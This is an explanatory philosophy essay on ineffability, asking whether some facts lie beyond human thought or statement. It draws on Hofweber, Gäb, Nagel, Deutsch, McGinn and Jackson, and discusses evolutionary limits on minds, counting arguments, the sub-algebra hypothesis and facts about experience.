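# Ineffability and incommensurable concepts: whether a mind can have thoughts that its interpreters cannot state

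## What it means for a thought to be beyond statement

Something is ineffable if it cannot be put into words. For most of its history, ineffability was a religious idea. Mystics called God, nirvana or the Dao ineffable, and William James listed ineffability as the first of four marks of mystical experience. More recently, philosophers of language and metaphysicians have asked more broadly whether there are facts that humans can neither think nor say, and whether another kind of mind might think them.

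In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (2017), Thomas Hofweber imagines a visitor from another world that has learned our language and talks with us easily about most things, but knows a fact it cannot convey to us. It can coin words, draw analogies and start again as often as it likes, but nothing helps. It can only tell us that creatures like us cannot grasp the fact. This example illustrates what an ineffable fact would be. The main task is to distinguish such a fact from the many other things people mean when they say that words fail them.

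### The basic terms

A proposition is what a sentence expresses or a thought represents, and it can be true or false. "Grass is green" and the German "Gras ist grün" express the same proposition, so each translates the other. A fact is a true proposition, or whatever in the world makes it true; the difference seldom matters.

Concepts are parts of propositions. In *Ineffability*, Sebastian Gäb (2020) gives the example of the word "lemon", which applies to any past, present or future lemon and which nobody can understand as a word for lemons without already having the concept. Reference is the relation between a word or thought and the thing it is about. For example, "Socrates" refers to Socrates even though nobody alive has met him.

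A representation is an internal state of a mind, or of an artificial neural network, that carries content or information about something. Philosophers also use the word for sentences and pictures. Content differs from information. In Gäb's example, an oven light stays on until the oven reaches a set temperature. The light carries information because it shows which of two states the oven is in, but it means nothing until somebody interprets it.

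Other fields use these words more loosely. *Use and usability* (2026), a comparison of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, distinguishes several notions that suit different research programmes, and something can fit one notion without fitting another. People with blindsight, for instance, have visual representations that shape their behaviour without any conscious seeing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, defines a concept as any distinct, reusable unit of information. That definition does not require the unit to form part of a thought that could be true or false, so a network could have a great many concepts in this sense and no thoughts.

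### What the question leaves out

"I can't tell you how happy I am to see you" looks like a confession that language has run out. Hofweber thinks it is nothing of the kind. "I am maximally happy" describes the speaker's degree of happiness well enough; what the words cannot do is make the hearer feel it. Words may also fail to get a traveller onto the last flight to Raleigh, and he regards both failures as limits on the effects of speech, not on its power to describe. (Whether there are further facts about what an experience is like is a dispute of its own.)

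Hofweber also sets aside ineffable objects, which have a long history. A review of Silvia Jonas's book *Ineffability and its Metaphysics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives "the Absolute" and "the One" as examples, and lists ineffable propositions, contents and knowledge as further kinds. An object about which nothing can be truly said seems to be a contradiction, since saying so would itself be a true statement about it. Hofweber argues that facts do not raise this difficulty.

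Pictures also fall outside the question, even though someone might photograph a scene and be unable to say what was going on in it. In *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, Hofweber (2016) distinguishes photographs, which are accurate or inaccurate, from thoughts and sentences, which are true or false. He calls thoughts and sentences conceptual representations, and the question concerns only these.

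Other facts are tied to a particular person and time. If Hofweber thinks "I am hungry now", there is a sense in which nobody else can think exactly that, and in which he cannot think it tomorrow. Philosophers who divide propositions this finely end up with very many ineffable facts, but learn nothing from them about the human mind. Hofweber therefore divides propositions more coarsely, so that when he says "I am hungry now", he states the same fact as anyone who reports that Hofweber is hungry at that time.

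A fact can be unknown without being ineffable. The number of *Tyrannosaurus rex* that ever lived was either odd or even, and although too little evidence survives for anyone to find out which, anyone can ask. Hofweber reserves the phrase "deep ignorance" for cases in which we could not even ask whether the fact obtains. A fact can also be hard to understand without being ineffable. We can easily say that something exists, even though we may be unable to understand why anything does.

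The gap between thought and speech might also seem to matter. A mystic might claim a true insight that can be fully thought but that no sentence conveys. Hofweber excludes such cases by definition, since he calls a fact ineffable only if we can neither say it nor think it. Alexander Pruss (2025), in *The unthinkable and the ineffable*, offers an argument that human language can have a sentence for any fact a human can think. Suppose Alice is now thinking of one fact and no other. We can stipulate that "Xyzzies" is a sentence whose content is that fact, and human language then has a sentence for what Alice thinks. Pruss allows that some extensions of language need help from outside it, such as pointing at something. A hearer who had no idea what Alice was thinking would learn little from the stipulation, so it shows at most that a sentence could have the right content, not that it would make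 that content clear to anyone.

### Too long to say, and impossible to say

No human being will ever state, or hold in mind, the distance from every grain of sand on Earth to every other grain. Hofweber puts the number of grains at about 10^24, which gives roughly 5 × 10^47 pairs. A speaker who stated one distance a second would need about 10^30 times the present age of the universe. Yet each part of this fact is ordinary, for example that one grain is four centimetres from another. Hofweber calls the whole fact de facto ineffable, meaning that only a shortage of time and memory puts it out of reach. He is interested in whether anything would stay out of reach with unlimited time and memory, and from here on "ineffable" without qualification has that stronger sense.

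We still need to say what "in principle" holds fixed. Hofweber keeps the basic make-up of the human mind and lets lifespan, memory and location vary. Location matters because some philosophers think that nobody can have a thought about a particular object without some causal contact with it. If they are right, nobody on Earth can think about a star so distant that no signal from it can reach us. A person with the same kind of mind who lived nearer could, so facts about the star are not ineffable in the relevant sense. Hofweber concedes that the line between the mind's basic make-up and what can vary is not completely clear. Someone who could survey 5 × 10^47 distances at once would differ from us in more than patience, so the sand example may make the line look sharper than it is.

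Under Hofweber's incommunicability test, a fact is ineffable for us only if a creature that can represent it, such as the visitor, could not communicate it to us, however hard it tried to help. Facts about the distant star are not ineffable merely because we lack a name for it. The visitor can tell us its name for the star, and we can use that name for whatever the visitor means by it, just as we refer to Socrates through a chain of earlier speakers. A fact would pass the test if stating it required a form of representation that human minds do not have. Hofweber calls such facts structurally ineffable. The test allows the visitor to give us names for objects but not for whole facts, because we could then "state" any fact by saying that the fact so named obtains. Hofweber thinks this would be too shallow a way to vindicate the view that everything is sayable.

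### Gaps in a language and limits of a mind

Gäb draws a related distinction between two kinds of ineffability. A proposition is weakly ineffable in a language when no sentence of that language expresses it. For example, a simple arithmetic with signs only for the natural numbers, addition and subtraction has no way to write "5 − 7 = −2" or "3 × 3 = 9". One could object that "3 + 3 + 3 = 9" says much the same as the second, and much does depend on when two sentences count as stating the same fact, but the general point still holds. Gäb's earlier article, *The paradox of ineffability*, uses the example "your computer has just crashed". Ancient Greek had no way to say this, though new vocabulary and some teaching would fix that.

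Strong ineffability arises when the speaker's mind cannot form the concepts that a sentence would need, so adding vocabulary does not help. It is relative to a kind of cognitive system, and another kind might be able to form those concepts. Gäb illustrates this with Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland*, whose two-dimensional inhabitants, he says, could never acquire the concept of space. That claim is open to doubt, because human mathematicians reason fluently about spaces of four or more dimensions that nobody can picture, and a Flatlander with algebra might do the same for three. Convincing examples of something a mind cannot think, rather than merely cannot picture, are hard to find.

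Strong ineffability is similar but not identical to what Hofweber's test picks out. Gäb's formal definition describes a subject who cannot communicate the content of a mental state they are in, and his discussion includes people who have an experience they cannot bring under any concept. Hofweber would treat such an experience more like the photograph. For him, a fact is ineffable when human beings have no conceptual representation of it, whatever other mental states they have.

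### Whether the idea refutes itself

Calling something ineffable seems to say something about it. Augustine argued in *On Christian Doctrine* that anyone who holds that God cannot be spoken of must also give up the word "unspeakable", since applying it to God is already speaking about God. In 1956 the philosopher William Alston turned this difficulty into two arguments, which Gäb reconstructs. The first is that if God is ineffable, no predicate applies to God, but "ineffable" is a predicate, so the claim contradicts itself. The second is that anyone who uses the name "God" correctly must be able to pick out its bearer by some property, and that already means saying something about God.

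John Hick replied that "ineffable" is a merely formal predicate, like "can be referred to", and does not describe what God is like. Gäb does not accept this, because he finds the line between formal and substantial predicates unclear, and because ineffability is supposed to set God apart from everything else, which a predicate with no substance could hardly do. He instead applies the word to propositions. Some propositions about God are ineffable, but the proposition that they are ineffable can itself be stated. We can also express others, such as that God is the object of mystical experience, and these are enough to identify whom we are talking about. Mystics sometimes insist that nothing at all can be said about God, but Gäb observes that they usually do so during long discussions of God.

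The same answer works for facts in general. Hofweber's *Conceptual Idealism Without Ontological Idealism* (2017) distinguishes stating a fact, as "grass is green" does, from saying something about a fact without identifying it, as "my favorite fact is surprising" does. A person who says that some fact is beyond human statement is saying something about that fact without stating it. Hofweber accepts that nobody can ever give an example of an ineffable fact. Any case for such facts has to rest on general considerations, much as one may have reason to believe that a book contains a misprint without having found it.

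Sentences that nobody can utter truly are another source of confusion. I cannot truly say "I am sleeping", but the proposition is clear and a bystander can state it. Hofweber gives a harder case, an object about which nobody ever thinks anything. We are able to think that nobody ever thinks about this object, but doing so would make the thought false.

### Three questions

If the notion is coherent, we must still ask whether any ineffable facts exist, whether another mind could think them, and whether an interpreter (anyone trying to say what another mind's words or internal states mean) could know that it was thinking them.

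Hofweber thinks the first question can be answered without the second, since the facts would exist whether or not any alien or god existed to think them. Gäb connects the two questions. He takes a proposition to be something that some possible being could represent, so whatever is ineffable for us can be said in some possible language, even if only God's. Pruss adds that God might be able to think a certain fact only together with infinitely many of its consequences, and that we might have no way of singling it out, even by stipulation.

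The interpreter's question is harder to answer than the story of the visitor suggests, because the test covers every possible attempt at explanation and an interpreter can observe only a finite number of failures. A visitor that failed might be a bad teacher, or might have nothing to explain.

The main positions are these:

- Thomas Nagel holds that reality very probably includes facts that human beings could never conceive.
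- Hofweber, having set out the case for such facts, rejects it, and in *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality* (2023) he argues that human minds constrain what facts there are without making the things the facts are about.
- Krasimira Filcheva (2017), in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, argues that if some aspects of reality are ineffable for us, we should not think of them as facts or truths.
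- Donald Davidson argued that we can make no sense of a language that nobody could translate into ours.
- Thomas Kuhn held that some concepts have no equivalent in ours and that we can learn them all the same.
- Matti Eklund thinks that there could be languages whose expressions have kinds of meaning unknown in any human language, and that reality might have a structure to match.
- Nikhil Mahant (2025), in a review of Eklund's *Alien Structure*, doubts that the outward form of a language can show whether its contents are alien, since aliens might utter English sentences and mean something no English speaker means; Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, he notes, have suggested that the contents of AI outputs may be alien in this way.

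## The case that some facts are beyond human thought

The effability thesis is that humans can in principle state or think every fact. Hofweber eventually accepts it because of what he takes "every fact" to mean, but first he builds a case against it. On the ordinary view, facts exist whether or not anyone can represent them, and he thinks anyone who holds this view should also believe in ineffable facts. He gives four arguments, which vary a good deal in strength.

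### Minds that evolved for a narrow environment

We can only have thoughts that minds like ours can form. Human minds evolved under pressure to deal with medium-sized, fairly stable objects, such as food and predators. Nothing in that history selected for the ability to represent reality as a whole, and we already know that parts of reality, such as the very small, are nothing like the world our ancestors dealt with. Hofweber concludes that we should expect a built-in limit on what we can represent.

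The idea predates his version, and he credits Jerry Fodor, Noam Chomsky and Thomas Nagel. Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) report in *The end of science?* that Chomsky regards such limits as a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. They also describe Steven Pinker's argument that, because brainpower requires a lot of resources, natural selection would not have favored the ability to understand the universe if our ancestors could spread their genes without it.

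Fodor (1983) argues in *Modularity of Mind*, without any premise about evolution, that every finite cognitive system has an internal structure that restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". He called this epistemic boundedness. A later article, *Epistemic boundedness* (1993), points out that a mind can be bounded in several ways. It may lack the concepts to express a hypothesis, which is the case Fodor had in mind, or it may lack the syntax, or it may be unable to come up with the hypothesis in the first place. This last limit is not a kind of ineffability, because someone who would never have thought of a hypothesis alone may state it easily once a friend has suggested it.

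All these arguments are weakest where they move from a constraint on how we think to a limit on what we can think about. In *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, Vlerick (2017) objects that nobody has made clear how our genes constrain scientific representations, and that people often infer from a constraint that parts of the world are closed to us. He and his co-authors illustrate the danger with a story in which alien anthropologists visit Earth 40,000 years ago and find a species whose brains evolved for low gravity and slow speeds. The aliens report home that this species will never understand curved space-time or wave functions as long as its biology stays the same. The report was wrong, because humans came to understand both while their biology stayed much the same. Hofweber's own illustration has a similar weakness, since physicists now describe the very small with great accuracy.

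The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computation, has an explanation for the anthropologists' mistake. In Nautilus' *Are We Important to the Universe?*, he says that the knowledge in genes can only be about things that affected whether some gene spread, whereas explanatory knowledge is universal. If he is right, we can learn about our instincts from the narrowness of our ancestors' environment, but very little about our theories.

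We should be careful about how much we infer from the history of science, though, because its successes include only facts that humans turned out to be able to represent. A fact that no human could represent would not appear on a list of its failures either, because nobody could write the entry. The argument from evolution therefore gives us some reason to expect a limit, but no way to tell where it lies or how much is beyond it.

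### The honeybee and the economic crisis

A honeybee can represent where the nectar is, but it cannot represent that there is an economic crisis in Greece. In another version, Hofweber uses a squirrel, which cannot represent that social media are central to marketing. We can imagine gods or aliens who stand to us as we stand to these animals. They could state facts that are ineffable for us, just as we can state facts that are ineffable for the bee and the squirrel. The argument does not require such beings to exist. Unless we have some special reason to think that no possible mind could represent more than ours can, we should expect that some could. Nagel argues in the same way, and also imagines people whose minds never develop past the age of nine.

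A bee may be a poor starting point, because its internal states might carry information about nectar without having any content that could be true or false. Hofweber replies that this hardly matters, because the aliens could have propositions that we lack, and higher kinds of representation as well. I think it matters more than he allows. If we have propositions and bees have none, then we differ from bees in kind, and a step like that may occur only once.

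The philosopher of language Jerrold Katz defended a principle of effability, on which every proposition is the meaning of some sentence in every natural language. This principle nearly restates the effability thesis, so it needs independent support, and Deutsch tries to provide some from the theory of computation.

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, responds to the worry that artificial minds might become so good at thinking that humans would be to them as insects are to us. He argues that all thinking is a form of computation. An adding machine can only add, but a universal computer has a small set of elementary operations from which all others can be built, so it can run any program and emulate any other computer. Deutsch takes human brains to be universal in this sense, and infers that they can think whatever any other mind can think, with differences only in speed and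 memory, which technology can even out. Boudry and colleagues similarly suggest that animal minds may have rigid limits, like an adding machine, while ours are extensible, like a universal computer.

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has raised the opposite possibility, that some of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch responds in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), quoted in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He argues that if Rees means we lack speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees means we are qualitatively unable to understand something another mind could, he is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch thinks amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

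Neither half of this answer settles the question. Hofweber already grants us unlimited time and memory, so a shortage of either would make a fact only de facto ineffable. And a fact could have a natural explanation that other minds can grasp and ours cannot. The question depends on whether a mind that can emulate any computation can thereby have any thought.

Boudry and colleagues base their own case on tools instead. We cannot see ultraviolet light or detect gravitational waves with our senses alone, but instruments translate them into something we can perceive. Writing extends our memory. No climate scientist could model the planet's climate unaided, and probably no single physicist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, though the community of physicists does. People can keep combining such extensions with no obvious end. Boudry and colleagues therefore put the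 burden of proof on the pessimist, who would have to show that no possible combination, including those nobody has invented yet, would bring us any closer to the answer. They also expect that any limit we do meet will make progress slower and more expensive but never stop it at a definite point.

This is a good reply to anyone who declares a particular scientific problem insoluble, but it is less effective against Hofweber's question. A detector helps by converting its signal into a format that our senses already handle, and many tools for thinking may work the same way. If we lack the format itself, conversion will not supply it. Mathematics is the best counterexample, because it has given people forms of description that no one had before. But someone still had to be able to learn the new notation and think with it, so the success of mathematics shows that human minds are more flexible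 than they look, not that they have no limits.

The reply to Deutsch is that a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. Commenters on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* give several examples. One is the Ackermann function, whose value for the pair (5, 5) has too many digits to write out in the physical universe. With endless paper and time, a person could work it out by following the rules and still have no grasp of the result. Another is John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions sensibly by following a rulebook for manipulating characters. A third commenter imagines teaching a kindergarten child every operation of Boolean logic. The child could then carry out each step of a calculation about semiconductors, but would not know why, and could not work out a step again after forgetting it.

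These examples concern understanding, and a fact can be hard to understand without being ineffable. But the Chinese room also raises a problem about representation. The man in it represents the shapes of the characters and the rules for handling them, but not what the characters mean, so he could process a message about an economic crisis without having any thought about an economy. Similarly, a person who emulated an alien mind by hand would have thoughts about the steps of the emulation. If the alien's thought occurred anywhere, it would be in the whole system of person, paper and rules.

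Fodor made the related point that even if complicated mental processes could in principle be built from simple ones, it does not follow that any learning mechanism would build them in a growing mind. He also doubted that anyone really thinks the brain is much like a Turing machine, the idealised computer on which the idea of universality rests.

One of the LessWrong commenters suggests a way to defend Deutsch. If engineers added hardware to a human brain so gradually and smoothly that it came to feel like part of the person's own mind, that person might eventually understand anything, but still could not explain it to their earlier self. Whether this would vindicate Deutsch depends on whether his claim allows our basic make-up to change. Hofweber asks what a mind with that make-up can represent, and the enhanced person would no longer have it. If Deutsch means that people could turn themselves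 into beings who can think everything, he may be right, but some facts could still be ineffable for us.

### More facts than sentences

The counting argument looks like a proof. A human language has finitely many basic words, and each sentence is a finite string of them. We could therefore list all the sentences, shortest first, with sentences of the same length in alphabetical order. Mathematicians call a collection countable if its members can all go in a list like this, even an endless one.

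The real numbers, which include every infinite decimal, are not countable. Any list of them is incomplete, because we can construct a decimal that differs from every number on the list. If the first number has a 5 in its first decimal place, the new decimal has a 4 there, and otherwise it has a 5. We choose its second place in the same way from the second place of the second number, its third from the third place of the third, and so on. Hofweber points out that for each real number there is a separate fact, that it is a real number. There are then more facts than sentences, and it seems that most facts must go unstated.

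This argument has a gap, because a single sentence can state different facts on different occasions. "I'll have another one of those" means one thing in a bakery and another in a bar. Hofweber doubts that this helps much, since it is hard to see how anyone could point at a real number. He also gives a more general version of the argument. However many facts we can state, some set S has more members. For each member a of S, it is a fact that a is a member of S, so most of these facts must be ineffable.

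He replies that the argument is only a count of objects. On the notion of ineffability that interests him, we may refer to any object, because a being that can refer to it could give us a name for it. We can then use the words "x is a real number" to state a different fact for each real number x, such as π or the square root of 2. Stating all these facts requires only one concept, that of a real number, which we already have. The general version of the argument fails for the same reason. "x is a member of S" gives us a statable fact for each member of S, so there are at least as many statable facts as members of S. This contradicts the assumption that S has more members than there are statable facts.

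The effability thesis requires only that for each fact there be some possible occasion on which a human being states it, so the fact that no human language could contain uncountably many names does not refute it. A more serious worry is that most real numbers have no finite definition, so it is unclear how even a very capable visitor would single one out for us. Hofweber sees no reason to think that any object is beyond the reach of every possible mind, including God's. Someone who disagreed could keep a version of the counting argument, but it would show only that we lack access to certain objects, not that we lack any concept or form of thought.

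### A match that nobody has explained

Being a fact is different from being something we can represent, but if the effability thesis is true, we can represent every fact. Hofweber thinks this coincidence needs an explanation, and that if we cannot find one, we should expect the thesis to be false.

The world's influence on our minds gives us no reason to think that we can represent everything, because a creature can survive by representing a small part of its surroundings well. Boudry and colleagues cite Nicholas Rescher's view that a world in which intelligent creatures evolve must be intelligible, but this would explain only why we often represent things correctly. Our ancestors may have become able to represent more and more over millions of years, and we may happen to be the first who can represent everything, but we should not count on such luck.

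The opposite explanation is that what there is depends on human minds, which would make it unsurprising that human minds can represent all of it. Hofweber calls this view ontological idealism and rejects it because electrons existed before people did and were much as they are now.

Universality would be another explanation, if it worked. Any mind past a certain threshold could think whatever can be thought, so our ability to do so would not be luck. Hofweber does not discuss this explanation. Universality would still leave part of the coincidence unexplained, because it compares our minds only with other minds. We would also need to know that every fact is one that some mind could think.

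The word "coincidence" makes the match between the facts and what we can represent sound stranger than it is. Half of the match is trivial, because every fact we can represent is a fact. We only need to explain why our capacities would extend as far as the facts do. A fishing net may catch every fish in a pond simply because it is larger than the pond. We would still want to know why the net was so large, and on the ordinary view of facts nobody has a good answer to the same question about our capacities. I find this argument more durable than the others, but it depends on the lack of an explanation and would lose its force if somebody found one.

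### Missing objects, missing properties and missing structure

The simplest sort of sentence describes an object as having a property, such as "the lemon is yellow". There are three reasons we might be unable to state an ineffable fact with such a sentence: we may have no way to refer to the object, we may have no way to represent the property, or the fact may not have the form of an object having a property.

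As we have seen, a missing object does not matter much, since another mind could give us a name for it. The same may be true of properties. Hofweber imagines aliens lending us one of their predicates, "is wallereanesfsa". We could then say that something is wallereanesfsa, and perhaps represent a fact by doing so, even if we did not understand what we were saying. He leaves open whether this would be enough to represent the fact. But Hofweber (2021), in *Why Our Natural Languages Are Ideal Languages for Metaphysics*, points out that even if it were not, the fact would be of a familiar kind. We would know that some object has some property, but could not say which property. He calls such facts content ineffable.

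Structurally ineffable facts would be much more foreign to us. The sentence "the road is wet because it rained" illustrates why there might be some. It uses "because" to connect two whole sentences, and nobody has found an obvious way to say the same thing by just describing an object as having a property, as "the lemon is yellow" does. Some facts, then, require a more complex kind of representation. We are fortunate to have the word "because", but other facts might require forms of sentence that are not available to human beings.

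A visitor could not easily help us acquire a new way of putting thoughts together, because we would have to use it ourselves to have those thoughts. By contrast, we can borrow a name without knowing much about its bearer, because a name only has to pick something out.

Hofweber thinks that the arguments from evolution and from the honeybee support the existence of structurally ineffable facts in particular. The bee seems to lack the whole kind of representation needed for thoughts about economies, not just a name for Greece. The case of "because" adds less support than it may seem to. It shows that one simple form of sentence cannot state every fact, but we already had the form that filled the gap. There may be other gaps that no human form of sentence fills, but we could not discover them by searching our own languages for examples.

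### Why ineffable facts would stay hidden

If there are many ineffable facts, we might expect to run into them, even though we cannot represent them. Hofweber imagines opening a door, seeing something that none of our concepts fits, and being able to say only "wow". This never seems to happen, perhaps because we can perceive only what we can bring under concepts, as Kant thought. But scientists don't seem to trace problems to a point where the answer is beyond anything a human being could state, either.

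A creature would notice most limits on what it can think. Hofweber imagines one that can represent only things whose English names begin with b. It could think about bees and butter but not about honey or flowers. It would run into its limits all the time, seeing things it had no concept for and asking questions whose answers it could not represent. If we are limited too, our limits must be arranged so that we don't constantly run into them.

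He explains how with an analogy from arithmetic. The integers are the whole numbers, including zero and the negatives. If we add, subtract or multiply any two of them, we always get another integer:

- 2 + 2 = 4
- 8 − 10 = −2
- 7 × 8 = 56

Mathematicians say that the integers are closed under these operations, and that they form an algebra together with the operations. But the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on are not closed under subtraction, because 4 − 7 is not one of them.

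Now imagine thinkers who have some basic logic and concepts of each integer, addition, subtraction and multiplication, but no concept of division. They can ask for the sum, difference or product of any numbers they can think of, and they can always state the answer. The rational numbers include every fraction, and infinitely many fractions lie between any two integers, but no calculation these thinkers can perform produces one of them. It would seem obvious to them that the integers are all the numbers there are. The integers form a sub-algebra of the rational numbers, meaning a smaller system, closed under its own operations, inside a larger one.

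If they learned to divide, they could reach every fraction. Suppose they instead learned about the number ½ but still had no concept of division. They could add it to the integers to get 1½ and 2½, or multiply it by itself to get ¼, and they would discover infinitely many new numbers. But they would never reach ⅓, because adding, subtracting and multiplying integers and halves only gives fractions whose denominators are powers of 2. They would have moved from one closed system into a larger one, and they might well conclude that they had now found everything. A thinker can therefore make a great discovery and still be unable to represent everything there is.

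According to the sub-algebra hypothesis, we are in much the same position. The things we can represent are like the integers, and relations such as causing and explaining are like the operations. Whenever we can represent an event, we can also represent its cause, and whenever we can represent a fact, we can also represent what explains it. We could then follow causes and explanations indefinitely without reaching anything ineffable, even if there were many ineffable facts.

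Even if some facts are beyond human thought, a human being would still be able to state the answers to ordinary questions, such as why my car won't start or what killed the dinosaurs, though we may never find those answers. The same goes for most scientific questions. There are a few exceptions, such as "What are all the ineffable facts?", which we can ask although we could not state the answer.

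If some facts are beyond human thought, however, we may be wrong about reality as a whole. Thinkers who knew only the integers could ask whether every number is an integer, and they would confidently and wrongly answer yes. We can likewise ask whether everything is material, or whether the natural world is all there is. We can state the answer, since it is either yes or no. But everything we are able to consider might be material while much of what we cannot consider is not, and the false answer would then look obvious to us. Hofweber concludes that we should be modest about such questions, though he does not think we should give them up.

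This may sound like the worry that a room is full of undetectable people, which should not stop us from counting the people we can see. Hofweber answers that we have no reason to believe in the undetectable people, whereas the four arguments give us reason to believe in ineffable facts. The reply is fair, but the hypothesis then depends heavily on those arguments. We would never encounter an ineffable fact whether the sub-algebra hypothesis were true or every fact were effable, so our experience cannot favour the hypothesis. The hypothesis does, however, stop our experience from counting against ineffable facts.

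Hofweber's remarks about explanation also contain a tension. In *Why Our Natural Languages Are Ideal Languages for Metaphysics*, he illustrates the threat of ineffability by supposing that we can represent ordinary facts but not the fundamental facts that give rise to them. If these fundamental facts explain the ordinary ones, what we can represent is not closed under explanation. We could start with a lemon, keep asking why it is as it is, and eventually reach a question whose answer no human could state. The ineffable would then matter to science as well as to metaphysics, and it would be less hidden than the analogy suggests.

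### Cognitive closure

Colin McGinn thinks that some facts about consciousness are beyond human thought. In 1989 he defined a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping the property or understanding the theory. He holds that the relation between the mind and the brain has a natural explanation that human minds are closed to, though other minds might find it easy to understand.

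This might not make the explanation ineffable. Hofweber says McGinn may mean a limit on what we can represent or a limit on what we can understand, and Boudry and colleagues think he conflates the two. They call a mind representationally closed to part of the world if it cannot form an accurate theory of that part, and imaginatively closed if it can have the theory but cannot grasp it intuitively.

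One example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can prove that it has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces, but it is doubtful that any of them can picture one as we picture a cube. Quantum mechanics is a more famous case. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, a critic of Deutsch's optimism argues that physicists accept the theory because it works, not because it makes sense. Even if that is so, they can write the theory down and test it, so it may be beyond our understanding without being ineffable. That understanding can also improve, since experienced physicists often sense that a result is wrong before doing the calculation.

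Much of McGinn's evidence concerns understanding. He describes the intense confusion we feel about how a brain could produce experience, but people were also confused when they first heard that the Earth moves. His other argument is more relevant to ineffability. He conjectures that we can make sense of things only by breaking them into simple elements and finding laws for how the elements combine, and he thinks consciousness does not arise from the brain in this way. If he is right about both, the obstacle might lie in the form of our thinking, as it does with Hofweber's structurally ineffable facts. Boudry and colleagues consider the conjecture speculative and say it has little to do with current cognitive science. They add that McGinn seems to need to know a good deal about consciousness to show that our minds are unsuited to explaining it.

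Hofweber's case for ineffable facts avoids this last difficulty because it does not identify any particular problem as unsolvable for us. But if we cannot represent the explanation McGinn posits, the sub-algebra hypothesis must have at least one exception. We can represent the fact that people are conscious and ask what explains it, but no human being would be able to state the answer.

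## Whether facts about experience can be stated

McGinn's example is a theory that nobody has, but experience may offer more familiar examples. People who have tasted durian seem to know something that no description could convey to anyone who hasn't. If what they know is a fact, a mind with the wrong senses might be unable to think it at all. This would differ from the case of a speaker who cannot make a hearer feel their happiness, because the mind with the wrong senses would be missing a thought as well as a feeling.

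### The bat

According to Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. Few people doubt that bats have experiences. Most bats perceive the world by sonar. Their brains compare their shrieks with the echoes to determine the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of things around them. No human sense works this way, and Nagel sees no reason to think that sonar feels like anything we can imagine. We might picture ourselves hanging upside down in an attic with webbing on our arms, but we would learn only what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat.

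We can still describe a bat's experience in general terms, such as a form of three-dimensional perception, or something like hunger or fear. Nagel thinks that each of these experiences also has a specific character that we cannot conceive. He asks anyone who doubts this to imagine Martians trying to understand us. They might conclude that humans have perception and appetite, but that being human isn't like anything more specific. We know that they would be wrong, and we would be making the same mistake if we concluded this about bats.

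Nagel concludes more generally that there may be facts humans could never represent, even if the species lasted forever, because our minds cannot form the necessary concepts. He thinks reflecting on a bat's experience can compel us to accept that there are such facts "without being able to state or comprehend them". He distinguishes these from facts that humans could have missed through bad luck. For example, transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite collections, would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Georg Cantor discovered them.

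These facts are not private to one individual, so they differ from the facts Hofweber sets aside, which are tied to one person and time. One person can often take up another's point of view, but Nagel thinks this gets harder the less alike the two are. He concedes in a note that the imagination is flexible. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and someone who knew what that was like might form a rough idea of a bat's sonar. Humans may therefore be able to partly understand a bat's experience.

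Nagel also proposes an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences to creatures that cannot have them. *Quality space computations for consciousness* (Fleming and Shea, 2024) discusses the quality space hypothesis, which suggests how part of this might work. On this hypothesis, we experience each sensory state in relation to other possible ones. A person blind from birth could learn that orange is more like red than like green, and in time the whole pattern of similarities among colours. Nagel expected such descriptions to convey much of the structure of experience but to leave something out. In the preface to a new edition of *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (2024) adds that he meant to put consciousness beyond a science limited to the methods of physics, not beyond scientific understanding altogether.

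### Mary and Fred

In Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), a scientist named Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned all the physical facts from a black-and-white television. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, these include everything in completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. If she does, and if she already knew every physical fact, then some facts are not physical, and physicalism is false.

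Jackson later became a physicalist, but his conclusion matters less here than his assumption that no lesson could have taught Mary what red looks like. David Lewis pointed out in *What Experience Teaches* that this assumption is not specific to physics, since lessons about immaterial souls would not have helped Mary either. If she learns a fact when she first sees red, nobody could have put that fact into a lesson for her. Daniel Dennett rejects the assumption. He thinks we cannot imagine knowing everything physical about colour, so we should not trust our sense that Mary would be surprised.

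Even if Jackson is right about Mary, what it is like to see red is not ineffable for human beings, because most people outside her room know it and she has the same kind of mind as they do. Jackson's other character, Fred, is a better candidate for having an ineffable experience, because he sees a colour that nobody else can see. In the passage reprinted as *The Qualia Problem*, other people learn more about Fred's experience after an operation, although they already had all the physical information about him. Whether his colour was ineffable for them depends on whether the operation changes their basic mental make-up or only their eyesight. Giving someone a bat's nervous system would much more clearly change their make-up.

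### Concepts that only experience can supply

A phenomenal concept is a concept of an experience that a person can acquire only by having that experience, or perhaps one very like it. Before her release, Mary can think of seeing red as "the experience people have when they look at ripe tomatoes". Afterwards she can also think of it as "this" while having or remembering it. Brian Loar compared such concepts to the ability to recognise something as another of the same kind. David Papineau compared them to quotation marks, because he held that the concept contains the experience or a copy of it, much as a quotation contains the words it is about.

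Phenomenal concepts provide the best argument that humans cannot have some thoughts. Having a thought requires having the concepts in it. Some concepts require certain experiences, and other creatures may have experiences that no human could have. Such creatures could therefore have thoughts that no human could have.

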